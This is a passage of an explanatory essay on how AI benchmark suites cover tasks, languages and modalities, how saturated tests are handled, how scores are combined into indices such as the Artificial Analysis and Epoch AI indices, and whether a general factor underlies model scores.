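The measured gaps depend partly on the audit. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the same list of 41 general work activities and finds that public benchmarks exercise only 24 of them. The missing 17 are physical and managerial. The agent audit's figure for skills, 85.4%, corresponds to 35 of the 41. The two audits examined different benchmarks and matched them to activities differently. The financial audit assigned activities to each benchmark as a whole, while the agent audit assigned them task by task, so a single task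 that involved some coordination was enough to count coordination as covered. Comparing the two figures therefore requires knowing what each audit counts as covered.

### Audits against lists of abilities

No government database lists the tasks that "intelligence" involves, so some researchers use theories from psychology instead. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* rates how much each test item demands of 18 capabilities, including reasoning, attention and knowledge of different sciences. It then compares what a benchmark's builders said their benchmark measured with what its items demand.

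Among 14 benchmarks, SciBench had the most overlap between the abilities its builders claimed to test and those its items measured. Its score was 40%, meaning that two of the five abilities on either list appeared on both. MMLU-Pro scored 17%, and nine benchmarks scored 0%, including tests based on the SAT and the LSAT, the US exams for college and law school admission. A benchmark that scored 0% may still measure some abilities, but none that its builders claimed. That score also depends on where the researchers draw the line between measuring an ability and merely using it. Still, if the labels are this unreliable, adding a benchmark labeled "reasoning" to a suite may not fill a gap in reasoning.

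A builder could instead choose items by ratings of the abilities they require. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) describes such a battery, with 19,535 items and no more than 10% from any one dataset. Hard items tend to require many abilities at once, so a model could fail an item for any of several reasons. Two AI raters also disagreed, with GPT-4o giving higher ratings for cognitive flexibility and Gemini 3 for semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings). A battery can therefore cover every ability it is meant to test without showing which ones a model has.

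### Languages and cultures

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audits 51 multilingual benchmarks, which together contain 242 datasets in 219 languages. The ten languages with the most digital text have tests in a median of 14 of the audit's 15 task categories, while 160 languages with little digital text typically have tests in one to three. In the least-resourced languages, translation and classification tasks such as judging sentiment make up more than half of the testing, while coding, safety and following instructions make up about 1% each. A model can pass every test available in one of these languages without having been tested for safety in it.

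The audit also found that 56% of the dataset-language pairs were translations from English. A translated question about American law tests whether a model can read Yoruba, but not whether it knows about the topics Yoruba speakers would ask about. The datasets with the most local content usually came from community projects, which cover few languages. Suite builders have therefore had to choose between covering many languages and covering each one well, and the suites with the most languages often provide the weakest evidence about any one of them.

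Newer suites have increased the number of languages covered more than the depth of testing in each. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025) covers more than twice as many languages as two earlier suites, which covered 70 and 83. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* has a multilingual index covering 16 languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese. The index tests each language with about 400 multiple-choice questions from a single benchmark. These results don't count toward the headline Intelligence Index, which is mainly in English, so a model could become much worse in Burmese without its headline score falling.

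### Long work with tools

This gap has narrowed the most. In its June revision of its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the limit on one test of professional work from 100 turns to 250, where a turn is one step in which the model acts and sees the result. AA-Briefcase, a test added in September, allows 500 turns. By November, evaluations in which models edit software, use a terminal or carry out office projects made up 60% of the index.

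AA-Briefcase's projects span several simulated weeks, but the model does each task in a separate run, without its own earlier submissions. Later tasks may come with standard files that replace those submissions. This keeps the scoring fair, since an error in one task can't carry over into the next. Errors can carry over in a real project, so the test doesn't measure how well a model works around its own mistakes or corrects them.

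The test also has only 91 tasks from four projects, and tasks in the same project share source files. For predicting how models would do on other projects, the effective sample size may be closer to 4 than to 91. If scores differed between projects by 0.2, as in the earlier example, an average over four projects would typically be off by 0.1. AA-Briefcase makes up 15% of the index.

*AgentAtlas* (2026) scores 15 agent benchmarks on six aspects of agent behaviour. Nine directly test whether a model uses its tools correctly, only one directly tests memory and keeping track of a changing situation, and none directly tests efficiency. Artificial Analysis has begun to cover efficiency by reporting cost and time beside its capability score, which doesn't measure them. In June it found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 and cost $1.78 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 and cost $0.04.

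Long tests also cost more to run, so fewer models have results. *One Capability or Many?* examined 421 model configurations on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July 2026, and only 103 had scores on all three of the less widely run tests of practical work. Comparisons on the newer tasks therefore cover a smaller and more advanced group of models.

### Interaction with people

In the audit of agent benchmarks, interacting with others was the skill category tested least relative to its place in real jobs. Only two of the 43 benchmarks were mainly social, and one of them had just 40 tasks. The audit also found that agents struggled more with retrieving information and coordinating with others than with self-contained work, especially on simpler tasks. These results came from older agents, so current ones may do better. But if the pattern holds, models score lower on the missing tasks, and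 an average that leaves them out is too high, as in the example with two halves.

The Intelligence Index covers conversation with users less well than it did in June. At that time, 14% of its weight came from τ³-Bench Banking, in which a model handles requests from simulated bank customers, but the November version doesn't include that test. In AA-Briefcase, the model is told that it cannot talk to the user and should write down its assumptions, while a good employee might ask a question first. AutomationBench-AA covers customer support, but the model works in the software that support staff use and doesn't talk to a customer.

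Real people are slow, expensive and different every time, which makes it hard to test two models under the same conditions. Simulated customers solve this only partly, since nobody knows how closely they resemble real ones. Suites will probably take longer to cover customer interactions than long tasks, which mostly required builders to pay for more computing and better test environments.

### Perception

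The Intelligence Index consists mainly of text tasks. Some of its evaluations also send images to models that accept them. One of these is GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long professional documents and gives every model the text extracted from each page, so a model can answer some questions without looking at the charts. Artificial Analysis tests visual reasoning and speech separately and doesn't count the results towards the index.

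Researchers also drop perception tasks when they need complete data. The study of 421 configurations left MMMU-Pro, its only benchmark with images, out of the main analysis because including it would have cut the number of models with scores on every benchmark from 96 to at most 66. That was reasonable, but the study's conclusions about the structure of AI capability therefore apply only to text.

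Gaps in language and image coverage can also combine. According to *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025), most multilingual tests with images cover between 4 and 30 languages, mainly those with plenty of digital text. Physical skills are covered even less, by two of the 43 benchmarks in the agent audit. Newer suites have begun to fill the gaps for documents and images, but have done much less for sound and almost nothing for physical work.

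### Reliability over repeated tries

Most suites report how often a model succeeds on one try, which doesn't show how consistently it solves the same tasks. Two models could both score 80% on such a suite, even if the first always solves the same 80 tasks in 100 and always fails the other 20, while the second has an 80% chance on every task. If they attempted each task five times, the first would solve 80% of the tasks on all five tries, and the second only about 33% (0.8⁵). Users can learn which tasks to give the first model, but the second may fail at any task.

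Five of the nine evaluations in the Intelligence Index already run each task three or five times. Artificial Analysis uses the repeats to make the average more precise, and doesn't require a model to succeed every time. It does require this in AA-AnalystAgent, a test of 80 data-analysis questions that isn't in the index. Humanity's First Exam, which Google researchers published in November 2026, also scores consistency. Adding a consistency score to the index would take much less work than closing the other gaps, since anyone with the stored results of the repeated runs could calculate it.

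### Solved tasks

Coverage can also shrink while the list of tasks stays the same. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models score about the same and are close to the highest score anyone can expect to reach, and stagnated when their scores are close together but far below that ceiling. Stagnation can come from a flaw in the test, and the paper cites OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

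A saturated task still counts towards the average but no longer helps to separate the models. Suppose two models both score 95% on five of a suite's ten tasks, and on the other five one scores 60% and the other 40%. Their averages are 77.5% and 67.5%. The saturated tasks have halved the gap from 20 points to 10, and the whole difference comes from the other five tasks.

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the expected error in that gap to get a ratio *R*. Their saturation index, exp(−*R*²), is 1 when the scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Saturation was high (0.7 or more) on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and very high (0.9 or more) on 14 of those 29.

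The count of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on how the study estimated error. The usual formula uses the number of test items, but the study used its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. On a test with 10,000 items where the top model scores 90% and the fifth 88%, this method gives a saturation index of about 0.82, which is high, while the usual formula gives practically zero. Applying the usual formula to all 60 benchmarks hardly changed their order from least to most saturated, but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

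Their method explains part of the finding that larger tests saturate less, because the expected error shrinks as a test grows, which automatically lowers the index. Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two, but this difference alone was not statistically significant. Keeping test questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

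Saturation can be good news, as Akhtar and colleagues point out. If a test is valid and every leading model does well on it, the models have mastered that task. The suite builder then has to decide whether to keep the test, and Artificial Analysis usually removes it. In January 2026 it dropped three tests that had long featured in AI companies' marketing, according to VentureBeat. It dropped IFBench, which measures how well models follow instructions, in June because the test no longer separated the leading models, and it dropped the saturated GPQA Diamond in September (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

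Removing solved tasks helps an index rank models but weakens it as evidence of how well they perform across a domain. Suppose a model averages 95% on 60 of the tasks in a population of 100 and 50% on the other 40, so its true average is 77%. If the builders drop the 60 easy tasks, the same model scores 50%. It would be wrong to conclude that the model can do half of the work, because the remaining tasks are the hardest ones and don't represent the population. The index's top score fell that January for a similar reason.

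A suite can serve both purposes by continuing to test solved tasks without counting them in the ranking. Artificial Analysis still runs IFBench on new models and publishes the results, though they no longer affect the index, so readers can notice if a new model has become worse at following instructions.

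## How many scores become one number

The method a suite's builders use to combine task scores can change which model ranks first. Most builders average the scores, count how often each model beats its rivals, or fit a statistical scale of ability. Most suites publish an overall number, but Liang and colleagues declined to propose one for HELM in 2022.

### Averages and win rates

The mean score is the simplest method. If a suite has *T* tasks and *s*(*m*, *t*) is the score of model *m* on task *t*, then

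mean score of *m* = (1/*T*) × Σ *s*(*m*, *t*)

where Σ means adding up over all the tasks. A builder who wants some tasks to count more can multiply each score by a weight instead, with weights that add up to 1.

The mean win rate looks only at who is ahead on each task and ignores by how much. For each task, the builder works out what share of the other models *m* beats, and then averages those shares. With *N* models,

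mean win rate of *m* = (1/*T*) × Σ (models that *m* beats on task *t*) / (*N* − 1)

The two methods can disagree, as an invented example with three tasks shows.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean score | Win rate, A and B only | Win rate, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.52 | | 0.44 |
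| D | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.47 | | 0.11 |

When only A and B are compared, B leads on the mean score, 0.63 to 0.54, because it is far better at task 3. A leads on the win rate, 0.67 to 0.33, because it is slightly better at the other two tasks. When C and D are added, B overtakes A on the win rate, 0.78 to 0.67, though the scores of A and B haven't changed. B beats C and D on every task, while A beats them on the first two but loses to all three others on the third.

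One advantage of the win rate is that the units of the scores don't matter. A builder can combine a percentage, a time in seconds and a human rating without deciding how many seconds are worth one percentage point.

### The change of method in HELM Capabilities

HELM's earlier leaderboards ranked models by mean win rate. For HELM Capabilities, their 2025 leaderboard, Xu and colleagues switched to the mean score because the win rate depends on which models are in the comparison, as it did when C and D joined, and because a small change in a score can reverse a ranking. If B's scores on tasks 1 and 2 rose from 0.60 to 0.62, a change that chance could easily produce, its win rate against A alone would rise from 0.33 to 1.00, while its mean score would rise by only 0.013.

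Xu and colleagues tested 22 models on five scenarios: MMLU-Pro for general knowledge, GPQA for reasoning, IFEval for following instructions, WildBench for dialogue and Omni-MATH for mathematics. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest mean score, 0.679, mainly because of its high score on Omni-MATH, but other models led on the other four scenarios. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet led on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, DeepSeek v3 on WildBench, and Palmyra-X-004, from the company Writer, on IFEval.

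Anyone who cared only about following instructions would have picked Palmyra-X-004, which came ninth overall. Weighting the five scenarios equally amounts to defining general capability so that mathematics counts as much as dialogue. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most capable model under that definition, but other weights would be just as easy to defend.

The lead was also small. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.674, so another 2.5 points on any one scenario would have brought it level. Scores can vary far more than that depending on who runs the test. Xu and colleagues found MMLU-Pro results for Qwen2.5 72B that ranged from 51% to 72% across sources. A 20-point difference on one scenario moves a five-scenario mean by four points, more than half of the seven-point gap between first and tenth place.

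### Equal percentages and unequal meanings

Averaging also counts a percentage point on every task equally. Kiri Wagstaff objected to this in *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012). A program that identifies species of iris with 80% accuracy might be good enough for a botanist, but someone who plans to eat a mushroom would want a program that spots the poisonous ones at least 99% of the time. Both accuracies range from 0 to 100%, but the same score means different things on the two tasks, so their average doesn't tell us much.

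HELM Capabilities combines scores that aren't directly comparable. A model that guesses at random gets about 25% on GPQA, which has four options per question, and about 10% on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten. For WildBench, three language models grade each reply from 1 to 10 against a checklist instead of marking it right or wrong. Xu and colleagues rescale the grades so that 1 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1. A grade of 7 becomes 0.67, which counts the same as getting 67% of the mathematics problems right.

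A suite's builder can correct for guessing by subtracting the score that guessing would earn and rescaling the rest so that a perfect score is still 100%. A score of 60% then becomes 47% on GPQA and 56% on MMLU-Pro. This makes the numbers more comparable, but it doesn't address Wagstaff's point that how good a score is depends on what people will use the system for. A suite meant to measure general capability isn't tied to a particular use, so its builder can't judge scores on that basis.

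The ADeLe Team, which developed the 18-ability rating scales described earlier, thinks an average over an arbitrary mix of items works well for a specialised system because the test resembles the system's job. But people use general-purpose models for an ever-growing range of tasks, so no particular mix of items resembles their use.

### The weights in the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis deals with the question of weights by setting them openly. These were the weights in its Intelligence Index in November 2026:

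| Category | Evaluations and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience 15%, Humanity's Last Exam (a revised set) 10% |

Because the weights are public, readers can work out how much each one affects the index. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 33.2% on GDP.pdf, the test of reading long professional documents, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 26.2%. At a weight of 5%, that seven-point lead adds 0.35 points to the index. If GDP.pdf made up the whole knowledge-work category, the lead would add 1.75 points. An index builder cannot derive the correct weight from the concept of intelligence.

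Some of the weighting is harder to see because it comes from how scores are rescaled. AA-Briefcase, the test of long office projects, produces an Elo rating, a measure borrowed from chess that rises when a model's work beats other models' work in paired comparisons. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The test's official weight in the index is 15%, so a lead of 90 Elo points adds about 0.7 points. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that without changing the official weight.

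An Elo rating, like a win rate, depends on the other models in the comparison. Artificial Analysis therefore freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, so that later models can't change it. This is a sensible fix, though a frozen rating still partly reflects which models were in the comparison at the time.

### Epoch AI's fitted scale

Mean scores compare models fairly only if every model was run on the same benchmarks, and often they weren't. The data behind the first version of the Epoch Capabilities Index covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but contained only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A model with results only on easy benchmarks would have an inflated average.

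Epoch AI's solution comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The researchers know only the scores, so they search for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the scores at once.

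An invented example shows how this links models that never took the same test. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 0.1. Model Z takes both and scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. By the formula, Z is 10 points above the easy test's difficulty and 10 points below the hard test's, so the tests are 20 points apart. Model X takes only the easy test, model Y takes only the hard one, and each scores 73%. Their plain averages are equal, but the fitted scale puts Y 20 points above X.

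Slopes differ a lot between benchmarks. WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on Epoch AI's scale, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its difficulty level, but nearly useless for separating the rest, because they all score near 0 or 100%.

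Epoch AI doesn't have to set the weights by hand, since the fit gives more influence to benchmarks that separate the models well. But the choice of tasks still affects the result. The researchers acknowledge in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. They also think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI warns that, because it fits everything together, a model's value may shift slightly when new results come in for other models. This is a milder form of what happened to A and B.

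The formula also assumes that each model has a single capability, which the researchers say is "of course not the case." They tried it because it was the simplest option, and it worked fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the predictions had an average *R*² (the share of the variation in actual scores that they explain) of 0.81, but the errors had a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

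Epoch AI partly makes up for this by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale. A model might have a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160, which means it does mathematics as well as a typical model with a general score of 160. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score even if it is very good in its own field.

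### A scale without a natural unit

The numbers on Epoch AI's scale are partly a matter of convention. The formula would predict the same scores if the researchers added 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if they doubled the capabilities and difficulties and halved the slopes. They fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The ratio between these numbers doesn't measure how much more capable GPT-5 is, because it depends on the choice of scale. GPT-5's number is 15% higher on this scale, but it was about 35% higher on the original paper's scale, where GPT-5 had 2.65 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 1.97.

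Temperature in Celsius also has an arbitrary zero, yet a rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals a rise from 20 to 30. Epoch AI makes a similar claim about its index, that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, disputes this. The equal steps come from the curve that Epoch AI chose. On that curve, going from 88% to 95% on a benchmark counts as about the same gain in capability as going from 27% to 50%. On a straight line that stops at 0 and 100%, the first gain would count for less than a third of the second.

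The data can't show which curve is right. According to Lewis, Epoch AI tried both, and they fit almost equally well, with *R*² values of 0.864 and 0.868. Lewis admits that the choice has little effect on the overall picture, because models' values on the index correlate at about 0.97 with their simple rank order.

The changing mix of benchmarks is a bigger problem. Epoch AI's researchers found that frontier progress nearly doubled in speed in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their original scale. Lewis notes that many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around then, just as companies began releasing models trained to reason step by step. By Lewis's estimate, benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Some of the acceleration may therefore have come from adding tests that suited the new models.

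Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive, and it fits equally well with a real acceleration that the index measured correctly. The researchers can reply that METR, an independent evaluator, found a similar speed-up with a different method. METR measures a task's length by how long people need to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Lewis answers that METR's test also joins an older set of short tasks to a newer set of longer ones, so both results could share the same flaw. I think the size of the acceleration is uncertain, but nobody has shown that it didn't happen.

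The same AI progress can look steady or explosive depending on the unit, and both readings can be accurate. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. A steady gain of 10 points a year would therefore be a straight line on a chart of the index, while the time horizon would quadruple every year.

Single benchmarks have this problem too. The version of FrontierMath discussed in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* contains 300 hard mathematics problems. If a new model solves 60 more of them than the last one did, the score rises by 20 points. The model could have improved broadly at mathematics, or the 60 problems could have been alike and it learned the one technique they needed. The post argues that combining many benchmarks probably wouldn't remove such distortions, since twenty that show the same trend might provide only about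 three separate pieces of evidence.

Despite these objections, the order of the models mostly holds, so a buyer can usually use the index to tell which of two models is better. Judging whether progress is speeding up, or whether a release was a big jump, also requires the steps on the scale to be equal, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

### Models that guess and models that abstain

Two models with similar totals can behave very differently. AA-Omniscience, one part of the Artificial Analysis index, has 3,000 factual questions that a model can decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right. A model that always guesses has a rate near 100%, and one that always declines to answer has a rate of 0%.

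Leading models had very different rates in 2026. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. On an October version of the test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%. That version dropped some questions that had become too easy, so the comparison with GPT-6 Astra is rough, but the change is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

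Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but it gave more wrong answers than Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable 5.1's net score was 46, so it must have got about 22% of the questions wrong. That is roughly two-thirds of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score was 54. Combined with its hallucination rate, this implies that it got about 59% right and about 5% wrong.

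Whether Fable 5.1 or Carbon is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A quiz contestant who loses nothing for a wrong answer is better off with Fable 5.1. For a pharmacist checking doses, a wrong answer is much worse than none. Carbon scores higher on this test if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one.

In the index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10%, and avoiding hallucination has 5%. Carbon's combined advantage on the two adds about two points out of 100. A 13-point lead on the main coding test would add about the same, so the total doesn't show whether a model writes better software or hallucinates less. Artificial Analysis publishes the separate results, but a reader has to look them up.

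Nathan Lambert, who works on the Olmo language models at the research institute Ai2, goes further in the newsletter Interconnects, advocating "no averaging across our evaluation suite" when presenting Olmo's results because an average can hide one result that is completely different from the rest. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) also objects to describing the gap between open and closed models as a single number, because this hides which capabilities the open models have caught up on. Lambert admits to having no obvious way to improve the Artificial Analysis index.

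### Difficulty inside MMLU

An average can hide differences even within a single benchmark. MMLU's designers put 19 of its 57 subjects, or a third, in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Paquin and Jain (2026) report in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* that these subjects contain only 22% of the questions. Pooling all the questions therefore gives STEM a weight of 22%, while averaging the 57 subject scores gives it 33%.

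An MMLU score can legitimately be computed by pooling all the questions or by averaging the subject scores, and the choice can change a ranking. Suppose one model scores 50% on every STEM subject and 80% on every other subject, while another scores 75% on every STEM subject and 72% on the rest. Pooling the questions puts the first model ahead, 73.3% to 72.7%, but averaging the subjects puts the second ahead, 73% to 70%.

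Paquin and Jain checked how much this matters for real models, using the answers of 1,000 open models to all 14,042 test questions. They estimated each question's difficulty and each model's ability with a formula much like Epoch AI's, but applied to single questions. Of the 50 models with the best overall scores, 46 were also in the top 50 on the non-STEM questions, but only 39 were in the top 50 on STEM. Someone who picked a model for scientific work at random from the overall top 50 would have chosen one outside the STEM top 50 about 22% of the time.

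That figure overstates the problem, as Paquin and Jain acknowledge. A ranking based on fewer questions is noisier, and when they ranked models on random sets of questions the same size as the STEM set, about 14% of the top 50 dropped out. When they used whole subjects drawn at random, 22% did, the same as for STEM. The mismatch matters to anyone choosing a model, but it is weak evidence that STEM questions measure a different ability.

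Paquin and Jain found slightly better evidence in the questions themselves. In STEM subjects, questions that name more people, places and other specific things tend to be harder. Outside STEM, the number of names makes no difference. They think names in a STEM question are extra conditions to reason about, while elsewhere they are cues that help a model recall the answer. This was the only one of nine such comparisons that passed all their statistical checks, and the nine features together explained less than 4% of the differences in difficulty. This evidence doesn't establish their broader conclusion that MMLU mainly measures recall rather than reasoning.

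They also estimated that models' STEM and non-STEM abilities correlate at 0.965. Most of the models were about equally strong in both, so the average summarizes them well. It is a bad summary for a few models, such as Qwen2-72B, which had extra training in reasoning and was much better at STEM than its overall score suggests.

### The comparison with GDP

Most people who publish a single score know that it is imperfect. Artificial Analysis says its index has limitations and may not apply directly to every use, but is confident that it is the most useful summary available. Liang and colleagues' comparison with gross domestic product (GDP) supports this defence, since governments use GDP to make decisions while knowing that it doesn't capture everything about an economy.

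Single benchmarks often stop being useful within a few years or even months, so a chart of progress since 2023 has to combine several of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists tracking trends over longer periods as one of the index's main purposes. The combined number may also be more informative than its parts. Epoch AI tested how well different measures predicted METR's time horizons. Its index had an *R*² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath did better than the index, with 0.97, but on only about ten models.

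The comparison with GDP fails because benchmarks have no prices to serve as weights. Statisticians can add haircuts to steel because both have prices, which reflect what people are willing to pay. A benchmark index builder has to decide how much mathematics is worth compared with customer support. Lewis thinks that economic measures, such as what customers will pay for a better model, are the least bad way to summarise AI progress because they measure something people care about directly. An index builder could move in this direction by weighting tasks by the wages people earn for doing them. The index would then measure economic value, which is narrower than general capability but much easier to define.

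A builder who keeps a single number can also check how much the ranking depends on the weights. In the example with four models, B beats C and D on every task, so no choice of weights could put either of them ahead. A beats B on the mean score only if task 3 gets less than about 3% of the weight. In HELM Capabilities, by contrast, a small shift of weight from mathematics to general knowledge would probably swap the top two models.

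## Whether the shared pattern in scores is a general ability

AI models that do well on one test mostly do well on others, so an overall score loses less information than it would if their results were unrelated. Psychologists found the same pattern in people's test scores more than a century ago, and they still disagree about whether one ability causes it.

### Spearman and factor analysis

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. Researchers measure this tendency with a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise exactly in step, 0 when one score doesn't help predict the other, and negative when high scores on one test go with low scores on the other. Spearman's correlations were positive, and he proposed that one hidden quantity, *g* or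 general intelligence, explained them all.

Factor analysis turns this proposal into a calculation. In the simplest version, a person's score on a test equals their *g* multiplied by the test's loading (how strongly the test depends on *g*), plus a remainder that affects only that test. If all the scores are on the same scale, the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Kovacs and Conway (2016) give the example of a vocabulary test and a mental rotation test, which correlate because both are related to the same hidden variable. With loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, they should correlate at 0.72.

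Researchers observe only the correlations between tests and must infer the loadings from them. If a vocabulary test correlates at 0.72 with an arithmetic test and at 0.63 with a puzzle test, and the arithmetic and puzzle tests correlate at 0.56, then loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 reproduce these figures exactly. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in a test's scores that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, or about 65% on average. The exact fit does little to show that a single factor underlies the scores, because a researcher can adjust three loadings to match three correlations. With four tests there are six correlations but only four loadings, so one factor can fail to fit and the researcher may have to add a second.

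Principal component analysis is a similar method that doesn't set aside the part peculiar to each test. It finds the weighted sum of the scores, called the first component, that captures as much of their total variation as possible. If *n* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, then

first component's share of the variation = (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*

The first component accounts for 73% of the variation in scores when ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.7, and 10% when the tests are unrelated. This share therefore mostly reflects the average correlation between the tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that in tests of people, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation.

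### Results for AI models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) believed their paper, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, was the first study of this kind on language models. It used results on HELM tasks, which correlated at 0.56 on average. The researchers settled on three factors, which they labelled comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (skill at predicting ordinary text). Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. The three-factor model fitted badly by the usual standards of social science, as the researchers expected with only 29 AI models.

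In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analyzed 591 models, which remained after they removed redundant ones from the 3,862 on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The models' scores on 12 benchmarks correlated at 0.73 on average. Ilić and Gignac first tried to group the benchmarks by abilities from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but this didn't fit the data. A general factor with an average loading of 0.81 fit better, along with a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. According to Krakauer, they interpreted the general factor as achievement rather than intelligence, closer to what a person has learned than to how well the person handles new problems.

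*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight factors, including general language understanding, long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tests but belong mainly to different factors, while a mathematics test shares a factor with a test of faithful summaries. Some of the factors are weak. The highest loading on "social and ethical judgment" is 0.38, so that factor accounts for only about 14% of the variation even on its best test. Across 13 models, the average of the eight skill scores correlated at 0.73 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. A plain average of the task scores correlated more strongly, at about 0.86. The eight factors describe a model in more detail than a plain average, but they don't seem to be a better overall measure.

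The 2026 studies mostly found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, all of which had loadings above 0.76 on a single factor. Krakauer's first component accounted for 90% of the variation across MMLU, GPQA Diamond, two mathematics tests and a coding test. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns analysed 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, and the first factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found a similarly dominant factor across six areas of creativity, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found one that accounted for almost 70% of the variation in its dataset.

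| Study | Tests | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maimon and colleagues | 44 | 60 | Eight factors |
| Burnell and colleagues | 34 | 29 | Three factors |
| Kearns | 19 | 4,395 | Five factors, one dominant |
| Ilić and Gignac | 12 | 591 | A general factor (65.6%) and a smaller one |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 10 | 156 | One factor (75%) |
| *AGC-Bench* | 6 | 83 | One factor (81.5%) |
| Krakauer | 5 | 19 | One component (90%) |

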